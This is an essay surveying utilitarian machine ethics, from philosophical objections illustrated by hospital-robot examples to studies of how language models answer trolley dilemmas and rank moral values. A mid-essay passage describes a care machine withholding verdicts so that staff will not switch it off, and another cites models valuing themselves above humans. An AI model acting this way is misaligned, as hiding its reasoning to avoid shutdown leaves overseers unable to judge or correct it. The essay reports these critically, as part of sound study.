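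In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim describe a company that testifies falsely against a manager accused of fraud, which sends her to prison and raises the share price. If violating her autonomy counts as −2 and the only stockholder gains 1 unit, the total is −1 and the company should not do it. With 10,000 stockholders, the total is 9,998. To block the false testimony, a designer would have to lower the value of the violation to −10,001, and Hooker and Kim see no reason why that value should depend on how many people profit. They direct this example at the duty-based programs that Jeremy's designers built later, but it applies to any method that adds up gains and losses. A utilitarian can fairly object that −2 is far too small for years in prison, but enough stockholders will outweigh any finite figure.

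Utilitarians can also reply that they don't treat many people as one. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, starts with a separate ranking for each person. If the robot has two patients and can reach only one in time, somebody loses out under any theory. This reply works well against people who object to all trade-offs between people, but poorly against those who object only to harming one person as a means of helping others, since letting Ben wait is not the same as taking his kidney for Ann.

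Grau concludes that this objection is just as strong against a robot as against a surgeon, and he thinks robots should not treat people as a utilitarian would. However, if some future robots could feel but had no individual identity, he thinks they could reasonably sacrifice one of themselves for the rest. Robert Nozick had considered a similar division, with utilitarianism for animals and strict rights for people.

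### Promises, desert and special ties

Under act utilitarianism, only an action's future consequences matter. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, two of Jeremy's designers object that what people deserve depends on what they have already done. The obligation to keep a promise also comes from the past. Suppose the robot has promised to see Ben at four, but could do slightly more good then by helping a stranger in the corridor. An act-utilitarian robot helps the stranger unless the loss of trust outweighs the extra good.

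Utilitarians reply that the robot will usually keep its promises, because patients plan around what it tells them. This reply is stronger for a machine than for a person, because if every robot in the hospital runs the same program, one broken promise is evidence about all of them.

Special ties are harder to accommodate. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and argued that if the man saves his wife because he has worked out that morality permits it, he has had "one thought too many". Grau discusses a similar complaint in the film *I, Robot*, where a robot rescues a detective with a 45% chance of survival instead of a girl with an 11% chance. A utilitarian could argue that the robot should have tried to save the girl if she had more than about four times as much to gain, but the detective seems to object to the robot calculating at all.

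A robot has no family, so being impartial requires no personal sacrifice from it. But people will want some machines to favor them. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes a utilitarian care machine called HedonMed, and first says that care machines can earn patients' trust only if they always put their own patients' welfare first. Later, it gives everyone's welfare equal weight, so that a doctor would leave Paul in mild pain if Peter needed the same drug to survive. Few people would object in that case, but a machine cannot always put its own patient first and also count everyone equally. A designer could argue that patients do best overall if each has a loyal machine. However, that argument supports a rule of loyalty, and a strict act-utilitarian machine would break the rule whenever doing so produced more welfare.

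### Demandingness

Act utilitarianism counts only the best act as right, so it can require people to give up most of their money, time and plans. Williams thought this attacked their integrity, because they would have to set aside the commitments that make them who they are. Susan Wolf argued that a perfect moral saint would hardly have a life of their own. Grau thinks these objections have little force when the agent is a robot, because its designer largely decides whether it has any projects to sacrifice. He adds that it may be wrong to give a robot such projects and then make it subordinate them to morality.

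The objection that act utilitarianism demands too much of the agent weakens the most when the agent is a machine, but the demands can shift to somebody else. A household robot that maximised total welfare might give its owner's savings to charity or leave to work for a needier family. The owner would then be making sacrifices for a morality they might not accept.

Norcross, in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, suggests that utilitarians stop making demands. Suppose Smith and Jones each have a duty to give $10,000 to charity. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. Smith may do his duty, while Jones will fall short either way. But a utilitarian with time to persuade only one of them should talk to Jones, because an extra dollar is at stake. Norcross concludes that the line between right and wrong has no importance of its own, even if one draws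 it between the best act and the second best. Under his scalar utilitarianism, acts are better or worse than one another by some amount, but none is obligatory.

Using Norcross's ranking for the hospital robot keeps the table of values and drops the deontic logic. The robot can still choose the top-ranked act without any concept of duty, and a robot that reliably achieves 95% of the possible welfare no longer counts as a wrongdoer. Dropping the deontic logic would matter more to regulators, who want to know what a robot must never do and whether it has broken a rule. Norcross's ranking also requires information about how much acts differ in value, which dominance does not use.

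### When should a machine follow rules?

R. M. Hare accepted act utilitarianism but thought people should rarely try to apply it directly. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, people look for a judgement they could accept in every exactly similar case, including those where they are in somebody else's position. Hare argues that this leads to the same judgements as act utilitarianism. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles from their upbringing, such as not lying. They need these principles because they often have little time and easily "cook" a calculation in their own favour. Someone in a difficult situation, for instance, can readily believe that a lie would do a lot of good and little harm.

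On this view, a surgeon should have a firm disposition not to kill patients, since a surgeon who thinks killing one would be for the best is probably mistaken. Hare refused to call such principles rules of thumb, because an engineer can ignore a rule of thumb without a qualm. He imagined smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the guards. He would be sure he ought to lie, but he would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

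Whether a machine should follow rules depends on how well it calculates. Suppose that in 10,000 cases, breaking a certain rule would gain 10 units of welfare in 100 of them and lose 10 units in the rest. A machine that judges each case correctly 95% of the time breaks the rule in 95 cases where it should and 495 where it shouldn't. Total welfare is then 4,000 units lower than if it had always followed the rule. To do better than always following the rule, the machine must judge each case correctly more than 99% of the time.

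*Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* argues that the right way to decide depends on an agent's capacities, so some machines should decide differently from people. One example would be HedonMed, which falls back on rules when it lacks the time or information to finish a calculation, then replaces their verdict when the calculation is complete. But Hare wanted people to have principles that would help them resist a tempting argument. HedonMed's rules are only stopgaps, so they don't protect against a completed calculation that is wrong.

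Firm rules also have drawbacks. McDonough (1992) argues in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people need critical thinking very frequently. A fast machine could do more of this thinking than a person, but every conflict would again expose patients to the machine's errors, and it may not have enough time to judge whole plans.

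Under the proposal, HedonMed would also have a decisive reason to withhold any verdict that it expected the staff to find so inhumane that they would switch it off. A utilitarian can defend this, since a disconnected machine does no further good. But it is worrying, because the staff could no longer tell whether HedonMed shared their values or was predicting what they would tolerate.

### Whose welfare counts, and on what scale?

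In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart judges an act by its effect on the welfare of all human beings, "or perhaps all sentient beings". Anyone programming a machine to follow this rule has to settle what Smart leaves open, which is whether animals count. Norcross would give equal consideration to the interests of animals that can feel. Oesterheld prefers a continuous scale of moral standing, because a sharp threshold would mean treating two almost identical creatures very differently. The programmer would still have to choose the values on that scale. If a mouse's life counts for a thousandth of a patient's, a robot should save 1,001 mice instead of one patient, but if it counts for a millionth, the robot can practically ignore mice.

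The designer must also compare welfare between people, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves as an extra premise. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* points out that patients can rate their pain from 1 to 10 when a doctor presses them. But Ben's 4 may be as bad as Ann's 6. A robot that took the ratings at face value would then help Ann before Ben whenever their needs were equal, and patients who understood this would have a reason to exaggerate. A nurse might notice that Ben never complains and adjust for it, but the robot would do so only if its programming or training had prepared it to.

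### Optimising a flawed measure

Even a mostly sensible value function can leave something out. Suppose the robot checks on a patient during the night. Each check brings 6 units of welfare, because the robot may fetch water or notice pain. But checks also disturb the patient's sleep, and $n$ checks cost $n^2$ units in total. The designer remembered the benefits and forgot the sleep:

| Checks per night | Measured value ($6n$) | Actual welfare ($6n - n^2$) |
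|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | −40 |

If the battery lasts for only three checks, the robot does as well as it could, and nobody has a reason to suspect the measure. With a better battery, it makes ten checks and its measured value more than triples, but the patient would be better off without a robot. Dominance doesn't help. Ten checks have a higher measured value than three whatever the nurse does, so under DAU the robot ought to wake the patient ten times.

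Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's drone had the same fault, since its reward left out the playground. Blocking bad behaviour doesn't correct the fault. In their experiments, an agent trained with a shield that blocked such behaviour usually broke its duty once the shield was removed.

Random errors can also mislead a machine that considers many options. Suppose a robot knows one act worth 5 units and considers ten unfamiliar acts that are really worth 0. Its estimate for each unfamiliar act is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If it trusts its estimates, it will pick a worthless act unless all ten estimates are too low, a 1 in 1,024 chance. With only one unfamiliar act, it would choose correctly half the time. The robot can avoid this by discounting estimates that look too good, but only if it knows roughly how large its errors are.

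D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, warns that a consequentialist machine will take unsafe acts when these maximise expected utility. It might sacrifice many human test subjects, for example. Before trusting such a decision, people would have to be confident that the machine's moral principles are correct, that its training instilled them, that it applies them correctly, and that its approximations are good where it can't apply them directly. Someone who was 90% sure of each, and thought them independent, should be only about 66% sure of all four. D'Alessandro would therefore put safety before morality where the risk is an irreversible catastrophe. He doesn't think switching to deontology solves the problem, because a machine that follows a standard deontological theory need not be especially safe either.

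### The case for a utilitarian machine

Act utilitarianism at least lets people find some of these faults. Anyone who reads the formula for the night checks can ask how it accounts for sleep, which is harder to ask about a vague instruction to care for patients. Anderson, Anderson and Armen hope that programming ethics will also make ethical theory more precise. Faults are harder to find if the machine learns its values from examples and nobody can read them.

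*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* adds that people favour those close to them, get tired and stop before they have considered everything, while a machine does not. These differences help a machine apply a value function but do not correct errors in the function itself. If the robot underrates Ben's pain, it will do so every night and on every ward that uses the same program.

Oesterheld argues that consequentialism is also easier to formalise than its rivals. Other theories distinguish direct from indirect consequences, doing harm from allowing it, and intended results from foreseen ones. He doubts that anyone can define these distinctions for a machine that may not think in causal chains as people do. He also thinks designers shouldn't want to, because the people a machine affects care about what happens to them and not about the machine's intentions. Under preference utilitarianism,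 designers need only a general definition of a preference, which the machine can use to work out what each person wants, so they don't have to list everything people value.

His doubt about formalising the rivals looks too strong. HERA already tests whether a harm is a means to a good result, if a modeller supplies the causes and intentions. Hooker and Kim write duties in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. One of their tests is whether an agent could still carry out a plan if everyone with the same reasons did the same. Someone who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails this test, because shops would lock up their watches if everyone acted that way. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) combines this test with principles of autonomy and utility, so utility is one of three requirements.

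These tests are not easy to apply either. An ambulance driver fails if he uses the siren whenever he is late for something important, because the city would crack down if every driver did so. But he may pass if he describes his reason as being late for a meeting with his boss, because that situation is rare. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is true of the agent's reasoning, and a program would have to find it.

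Oesterheld admits that someone still has to define what an object's preferences are. Defining them is most of the difficulty. Ben may want to get out of bed now, want not to fall, and by tomorrow wish he had wanted something else. The instruction "satisfy preferences" does not specify which of these the robot should count or how much weight each should get.

### Rewriting duties as values

A designer who accepts the objections could keep the formal theory and change the values, which philosophers call consequentialising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that one takes a theory of duties and ranks outcomes so that the acts with the best outcomes are exactly those the theory permits. For a theory based on the Ten Commandments, every outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment ranks below every outcome in which the agent breaks none.

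Counting every broken promise as bad is not enough. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If each broken promise is worth −1, Abe should break his, for a total of −1 instead of −2. Most people think he should keep it. The usual solution is to give Abe his own ranking, in which breaking his own promise counts for more, say −3. Keeping his promise is then better, because the total is −2 rather than −3.

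DAU can derive Abe's individual obligations from his own ranking. But if Bert and Carl also give extra weight to their own promises, the three have no shared ranking and therefore no group obligations. The same is true of cars whose manufacturers gave them different values.

DAU also has difficulty with risk. Suppose a designer ranks every history in which the robot kills someone below every history in which it doesn't. Any act that is certain not to kill then dominates any act that is certain to kill, so DAU forbids killing one patient for organs however many others it would save. But suppose a shortcut kills someone in one state and does slightly more good than the safe route in another. Neither route dominates the other, so DAU permits the shortcut even if the fatal state is very likely.

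EAU can forbid the shortcut, but the designer must then assign a value to a death. If a death is worth −1,000, a successful shortcut 10 and the safe route 0, the robot should take the shortcut whenever the chance of killing someone is below about 1%. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises his own theory of duties so that he can use decision theory when information is imperfect. This is probably the best reason to consequentialise a machine's duties. However, the designer cannot work out how large the penalties should be just from knowing which acts are permissible when the outcomes are certain.

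Campbell Brown argues that the method cannot reproduce a theory on which sometimes every available act is wrong. One proposed solution is a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. This does not work in DAU or EAU, because they rank outcomes by numbers, which cannot produce a circular ranking.

Consequentialising therefore extends the formal framework to many theories of duty, but the framework is then no longer utilitarian. The encyclopedia points out that one could just as well "Kantianize" utilitarianism, by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. The arguments for adding up welfare also don't support the new values. Suppose keeping a promise would make Ann worse off and benefit nobody. A value function with a large enough penalty for breaking the promise still ranks keeping it first, which violates the Pareto principle in Harsanyi's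 proof.

E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross objected that broken promises are bad because breaking them is wrong, so their badness can't explain why breaking them is wrong. Some consequentialists answer that people have a special responsibility for their own conduct, which gives them a reason to prefer outcomes in which they keep their word. A machine's designer could give the same answer. But if the designer changed Abe's penalty from −1 to −3 only because act utilitarianism required him to break his promise at −1, the designer was already relying on the duty to keep promises when choosing the new value.

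## Do people want utilitarian machines, and how do current AI models choose?

A hospital that bought an act-utilitarian robot would need its patients and nurses to accept the robot's decisions. Psychologists study this acceptance mostly with sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person's death would save several others. In the two best-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the lever version, pulling a lever diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

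In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments in which 316 people judged a human or a robot deciding whether to sacrifice one person for the good of many. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and they blamed the robot more for not making it.

This may show only that people want robots to do something. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which the robot could not simply stand by. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. An act utilitarian would normally rescue the two, because having caused the accident doesn't reduce how much they would benefit from being rescued. Findings about the trolley case also vary. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of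 AI agents* describes an experiment in which people judged an AI's action in the trolley case less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's, but judged the AI and the human similarly in the footbridge case.

### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

People's answers also depend on whether they would own the machine. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of Americans about cars that minimise casualties even if their own passengers die. Of 182 people in the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, the average approval rate was 23%. This low approval is consistent with utilitarianism, because one person dies either way.

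Far fewer people wanted to buy such a car:

| Survey | Car | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Protects its passengers at all costs | 50 |
| Third | Minimises casualties, with a family member on board | 19 |
| Sixth | No government regulation | 59 |
| Sixth | Regulation requires it to minimise casualties | 21 |

For buyers who care only about their own safety in the car, the self-protective model dominates, because it protects them at least as well whatever everyone else buys. The choice has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, since more people die if all buyers reason this way than if all choose the other model.

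A law could require every car to minimise casualties, but Bonnefon and colleagues warn that it might increase deaths by putting buyers off. Suppose 1,000 people would die if everyone drove ordinary cars, 100 if everyone drove self-protective automated cars, and 90 if everyone drove utilitarian ones. If we treat the last two figures in the table as the percentage of drivers who switch to automated cars, about 469 people die without the law and 809 with it. A regulator who wanted to minimise deaths should then allow the self-protective cars. The calculation is only as reliable as the survey answers, which people gave in 2015 about cars they could not yet buy.

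Participants in the more recent *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* also preferred utilitarian decisions, but attributed less moral agency to an AI than to a human driver.

### Trust in artificial advisers

A machine can also advise people and leave the decision to them. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read sacrificial dilemmas and said what they thought was right. Each participant then saw advice from either a human expert or an AI. The advice appealed either to the greater good or to a duty not to kill.

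Participants trusted the AI less than a human adviser even when the advice was identical. Their trust in utilitarian advisers depended on the case. When the death was a side effect of saving the others, as with the lever, 70% favoured the sacrifice, and participants trusted advisers who recommended it more than those who opposed it. When the death was a means of saving the others, as on the footbridge, 42% favoured it and 46% opposed it, and participants trusted the utilitarian advisers less. Some of this difference reflects whether participants agreed with the advice. After adjusting for agreement, Myers and Everett found that people trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of case.

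The second study, with 1,030 people, separated two parts of utilitarianism. One is willingness to harm some people to help more. The other is impartiality, such as giving money to a charity that saves many distant children instead of helping to buy a guide dog for a child at your son's school. Only 22% favoured the impartial choice in such cases, while 45% favoured the harmful one in the sacrificial dilemmas. Yet after the same adjustment for agreement, people distrusted only the advisers who endorsed harm. This distrust was stronger towards humans than AI.

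Participants were also less surprised by utilitarian advice when it came from an AI. Myers and Everett suggest that an artificial adviser could therefore raise options that a human would avoid mentioning for fear of seeming callous. But people can expect utilitarian advice from a machine without wanting it. Even among participants who agreed with the advice they received, those advised by an AI were less confident that they would agree with their adviser next time than those advised by a human.

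PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports that when the stakes were high, people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency than a warm one, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. When the stakes were low, they tended to trust the warm one more.

People may be more comfortable with a machine that checks decisions than with one that makes them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a study of 302 people in which the average preference for an AI was 46.9 for checking compliance with moral standards and 34.5 for making moral decisions. Participants thought an AI would have no selfish motive for relaxing the standards.

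### What developers ask for

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text and then train them further to shape how they behave. They have not asked the models to be act utilitarians. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat ethics as an open subject instead of adopting one fixed theory. It also sets a few hard constraints, one of which forbids Claude to help anyone attack people with biological weapons but does not require it to do whatever would prevent such an attack. An act utilitarian would reject that distinction. Claude can always satisfy the constraints by refusing, so they cannot conflict and leave it without a permitted act, as the rules about harm did in the burning building.

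The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by who gives them. Under the spec, models should consider the benefit of humanity when they interpret its rules, but not pursue that benefit on their own initiative.

These documents state what the developers want, but a model may behave differently. A model may also answer that maximising welfare is right but choose something else when given a decision to make. Even if its choices match those of an act utilitarian, it may not have made them by comparing totals. Researchers mostly have to infer a language model's method from its answers, whereas anyone could check Jeremy's by reading the formula.

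### What models say is right

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) put both trolley cases to four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, a hundred times for each wording. The table shows how often they endorsed the sacrifice. In every row except the third, the question was whether the user should carry it out.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
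| Lever, case mentioned by name | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Lever, case described in full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Lever, "Is it morally permissible?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Footbridge, case described in full | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. An earlier study suggested that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, but Himmelreich found no such effect for the lever. GPT-4o's low figure in the first row came mostly from refusals and unclear answers, and it was no longer low when the question described the case. On the footbridge, however, the reasoning models endorsed the sacrifice more often.

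The lever is a poor test of utilitarianism, because the doctrine of double effect can also permit pulling it. The two theories disagree about the footbridge, where the man's death is a means of saving the others. When the questions described the cases in full, GPT-4o always endorsed pulling the lever and never endorsed pushing the man. This pattern fits double effect better than act utilitarianism.

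GPT-4o-mini called pushing the man permissible 92% of the time but never said the user should do it when the question described the case. These answers are consistent, since an act can be permissible without being obligatory. But an act utilitarian would say the user ought to push him, so only the question about what the user should do tests for act utilitarianism.

A model can answer the same question differently on different days. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same model version and wording. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software around the model. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could also change models' judgements.

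Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the interests of others. In moral dilemmas, they favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study with 490 people confirmed this and found that all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", regardless of how a question about the same act was worded. Cheung and colleagues regard both tendencies as biases. Act utilitarianism gives no extra weight to inaction, so the models' preference for inaction counts against calling them utilitarian.

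The tendency to answer "no" can make advice useless. Suppose a nurse asks a model whether the robot should leave Ben to help Ann, and the answer is no. If she asks instead whether the robot should stay with Ben, the answer is also no. Under dominance both answers could be true, because the robot may have no obligation either way. But a nurse who takes "no" as advice against the act will do opposite things depending on how she phrased the question.

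Designers can also steer a model towards utilitarianism or deontology. For an experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), researchers built a utilitarian chatbot and a deontological one, both from GPT-4o. A validation study confirmed that each reliably gave the intended kind of answer.

### Models in groups

Discussion can also change a model's judgement. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and five open models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. Each model rated moral violations on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself. In dilemmas about directly harming someone to help more people, discussion multiplied the odds of a more approving rating by about 1.8. All six models became more approving, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.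 Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect.

Groups of people show a similar shift, which earlier research attributes to greater attention to consequences, but the models' shift seems to have other causes. Keshmirian and colleagues report that impartiality rose in the pooled results, but in their estimates for individual models it rose significantly in none of the six and fell significantly in three. Five of the six became more willing to accept harm as a means. Act utilitarianism requires impartiality as well as a willingness to cause harm, so a group that gains only the willingness has not clearly become more utilitarian. A hospital that tested one copy of a model would not learn what several copies might recommend together.

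Most of these tests offer only two options. That suits the experimenter, but act utilitarians compare every available act, and a third option is sometimes the best. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scored people and newer models on criteria from three ethical theories:

| | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
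| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88.5 | 80.9 | 83.2 |

All three models scored higher than people on every theory, but the models' own lowest scores were on the utilitarian criteria. These results don't support the idea that newer models favour utilitarianism over other theories. They also don't prove that the models prefer deontology, because the criteria may not be equally demanding.

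### Do the choices fit a ranking?

Maximising any value function requires transitive preferences, which Harsanyi also assumed. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to allow for inconsistent answers. The gap between outcomes $x$ and $y$, measured in standard deviations, is then

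$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},$$

and the model prefers $x$ with the same probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, $z$ is 1 and the model chooses $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

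A good fit shows that a model's preferences are orderly, but not that they are utilitarian in Bentham's sense, since a perfectly selfish agent can also have a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued themselves above humans, which is incompatible with giving everyone's welfare equal weight.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less order in models' judgments of moral wrongs. Between January and April 2026, they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, all with reasoning switched off. They left out Claude because it does not provide the probabilities their method needs. Each model judged which of two wrongs was worse, such as a physical injury or an act of disloyalty. The test covered seven kinds of wrong at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders,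 which gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model.

A model's choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one. Coin tosses would fit some ranking of seven items in only about one set in 416. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 of the 60 sets. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, it moved physical harm from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking.

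When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models produced a neat ranking with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Averaging can create such a ranking out of answers that have none. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Probability of judging | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
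| B worse than C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A worse than C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first order, the model rates A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the reversed order, it flips all three judgments, which again form a cycle. Yet on average, A is rated worst, then B, then C.

Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both orders, so their method could hide some inconsistency. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because the larger models they tested also answered more consistently when the framing of a comparison changed. Their outcomes varied widely, whereas Wasson and colleagues compared wrongs of roughly equal severity, and close comparisons produce more cycles in anyone whose judgement wavers.

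A model whose choices form a cycle cannot be maximising a fixed value function, but it may still be avoiding dominated acts. If none of three acts dominates another, dominance permits any choice between them, including choices that form a cycle. Wasson and colleagues point out that even a model with perfectly transitive choices may have reached them without weighing any moral values.

### Do models avoid dominated options?

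Choices between gambles give indirect evidence of whether current AI models choose as a utilitarian would. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared language models in risky choices and found two groups. Reasoning models came close to maximising the expected payoff and were less affected by the order and framing of the options. Conversational models' choices varied more with context.

Exact maximisers avoid dominated options when every state has some chance of occurring, but models that only come close to the maximum may choose them. A model that sometimes gives Ben clumsy help, worth 3, instead of proper help, worth 4, loses only one unit each time, so it could score well on average while repeatedly violating dominance.

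A dominated option can also influence a choice without being chosen. Proper help dominates clumsy help, but going to Ann does not dominate it. Adding clumsy help to the list could make proper help look better and draw choices away from Ann. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this effect in consumers in 1982. Researchers have begun to look for similar effects in AI systems. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), for instance, reports a preregistered test of a decision model called Jev. A model that switched from Ann to Ben when clumsy help was added would still satisfy dominance, since neither choice is dominated. But unless the two acts were tied, it would not be maximising a fixed expected value.

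A tester could use the hospital table to test directly whether a model applies dominance. The tester would ask the model to choose between helping Ben and staying on the dock, without giving it the probability that the nurse will come. Helping Ben is the only acceptable answer, but a model might choose it just because helping sounds kinder. The tester could then swap the two rows of numbers, so that staying on the dock dominates. A model that applies dominance to the stated values should change its answer, whichever act the question lists first.
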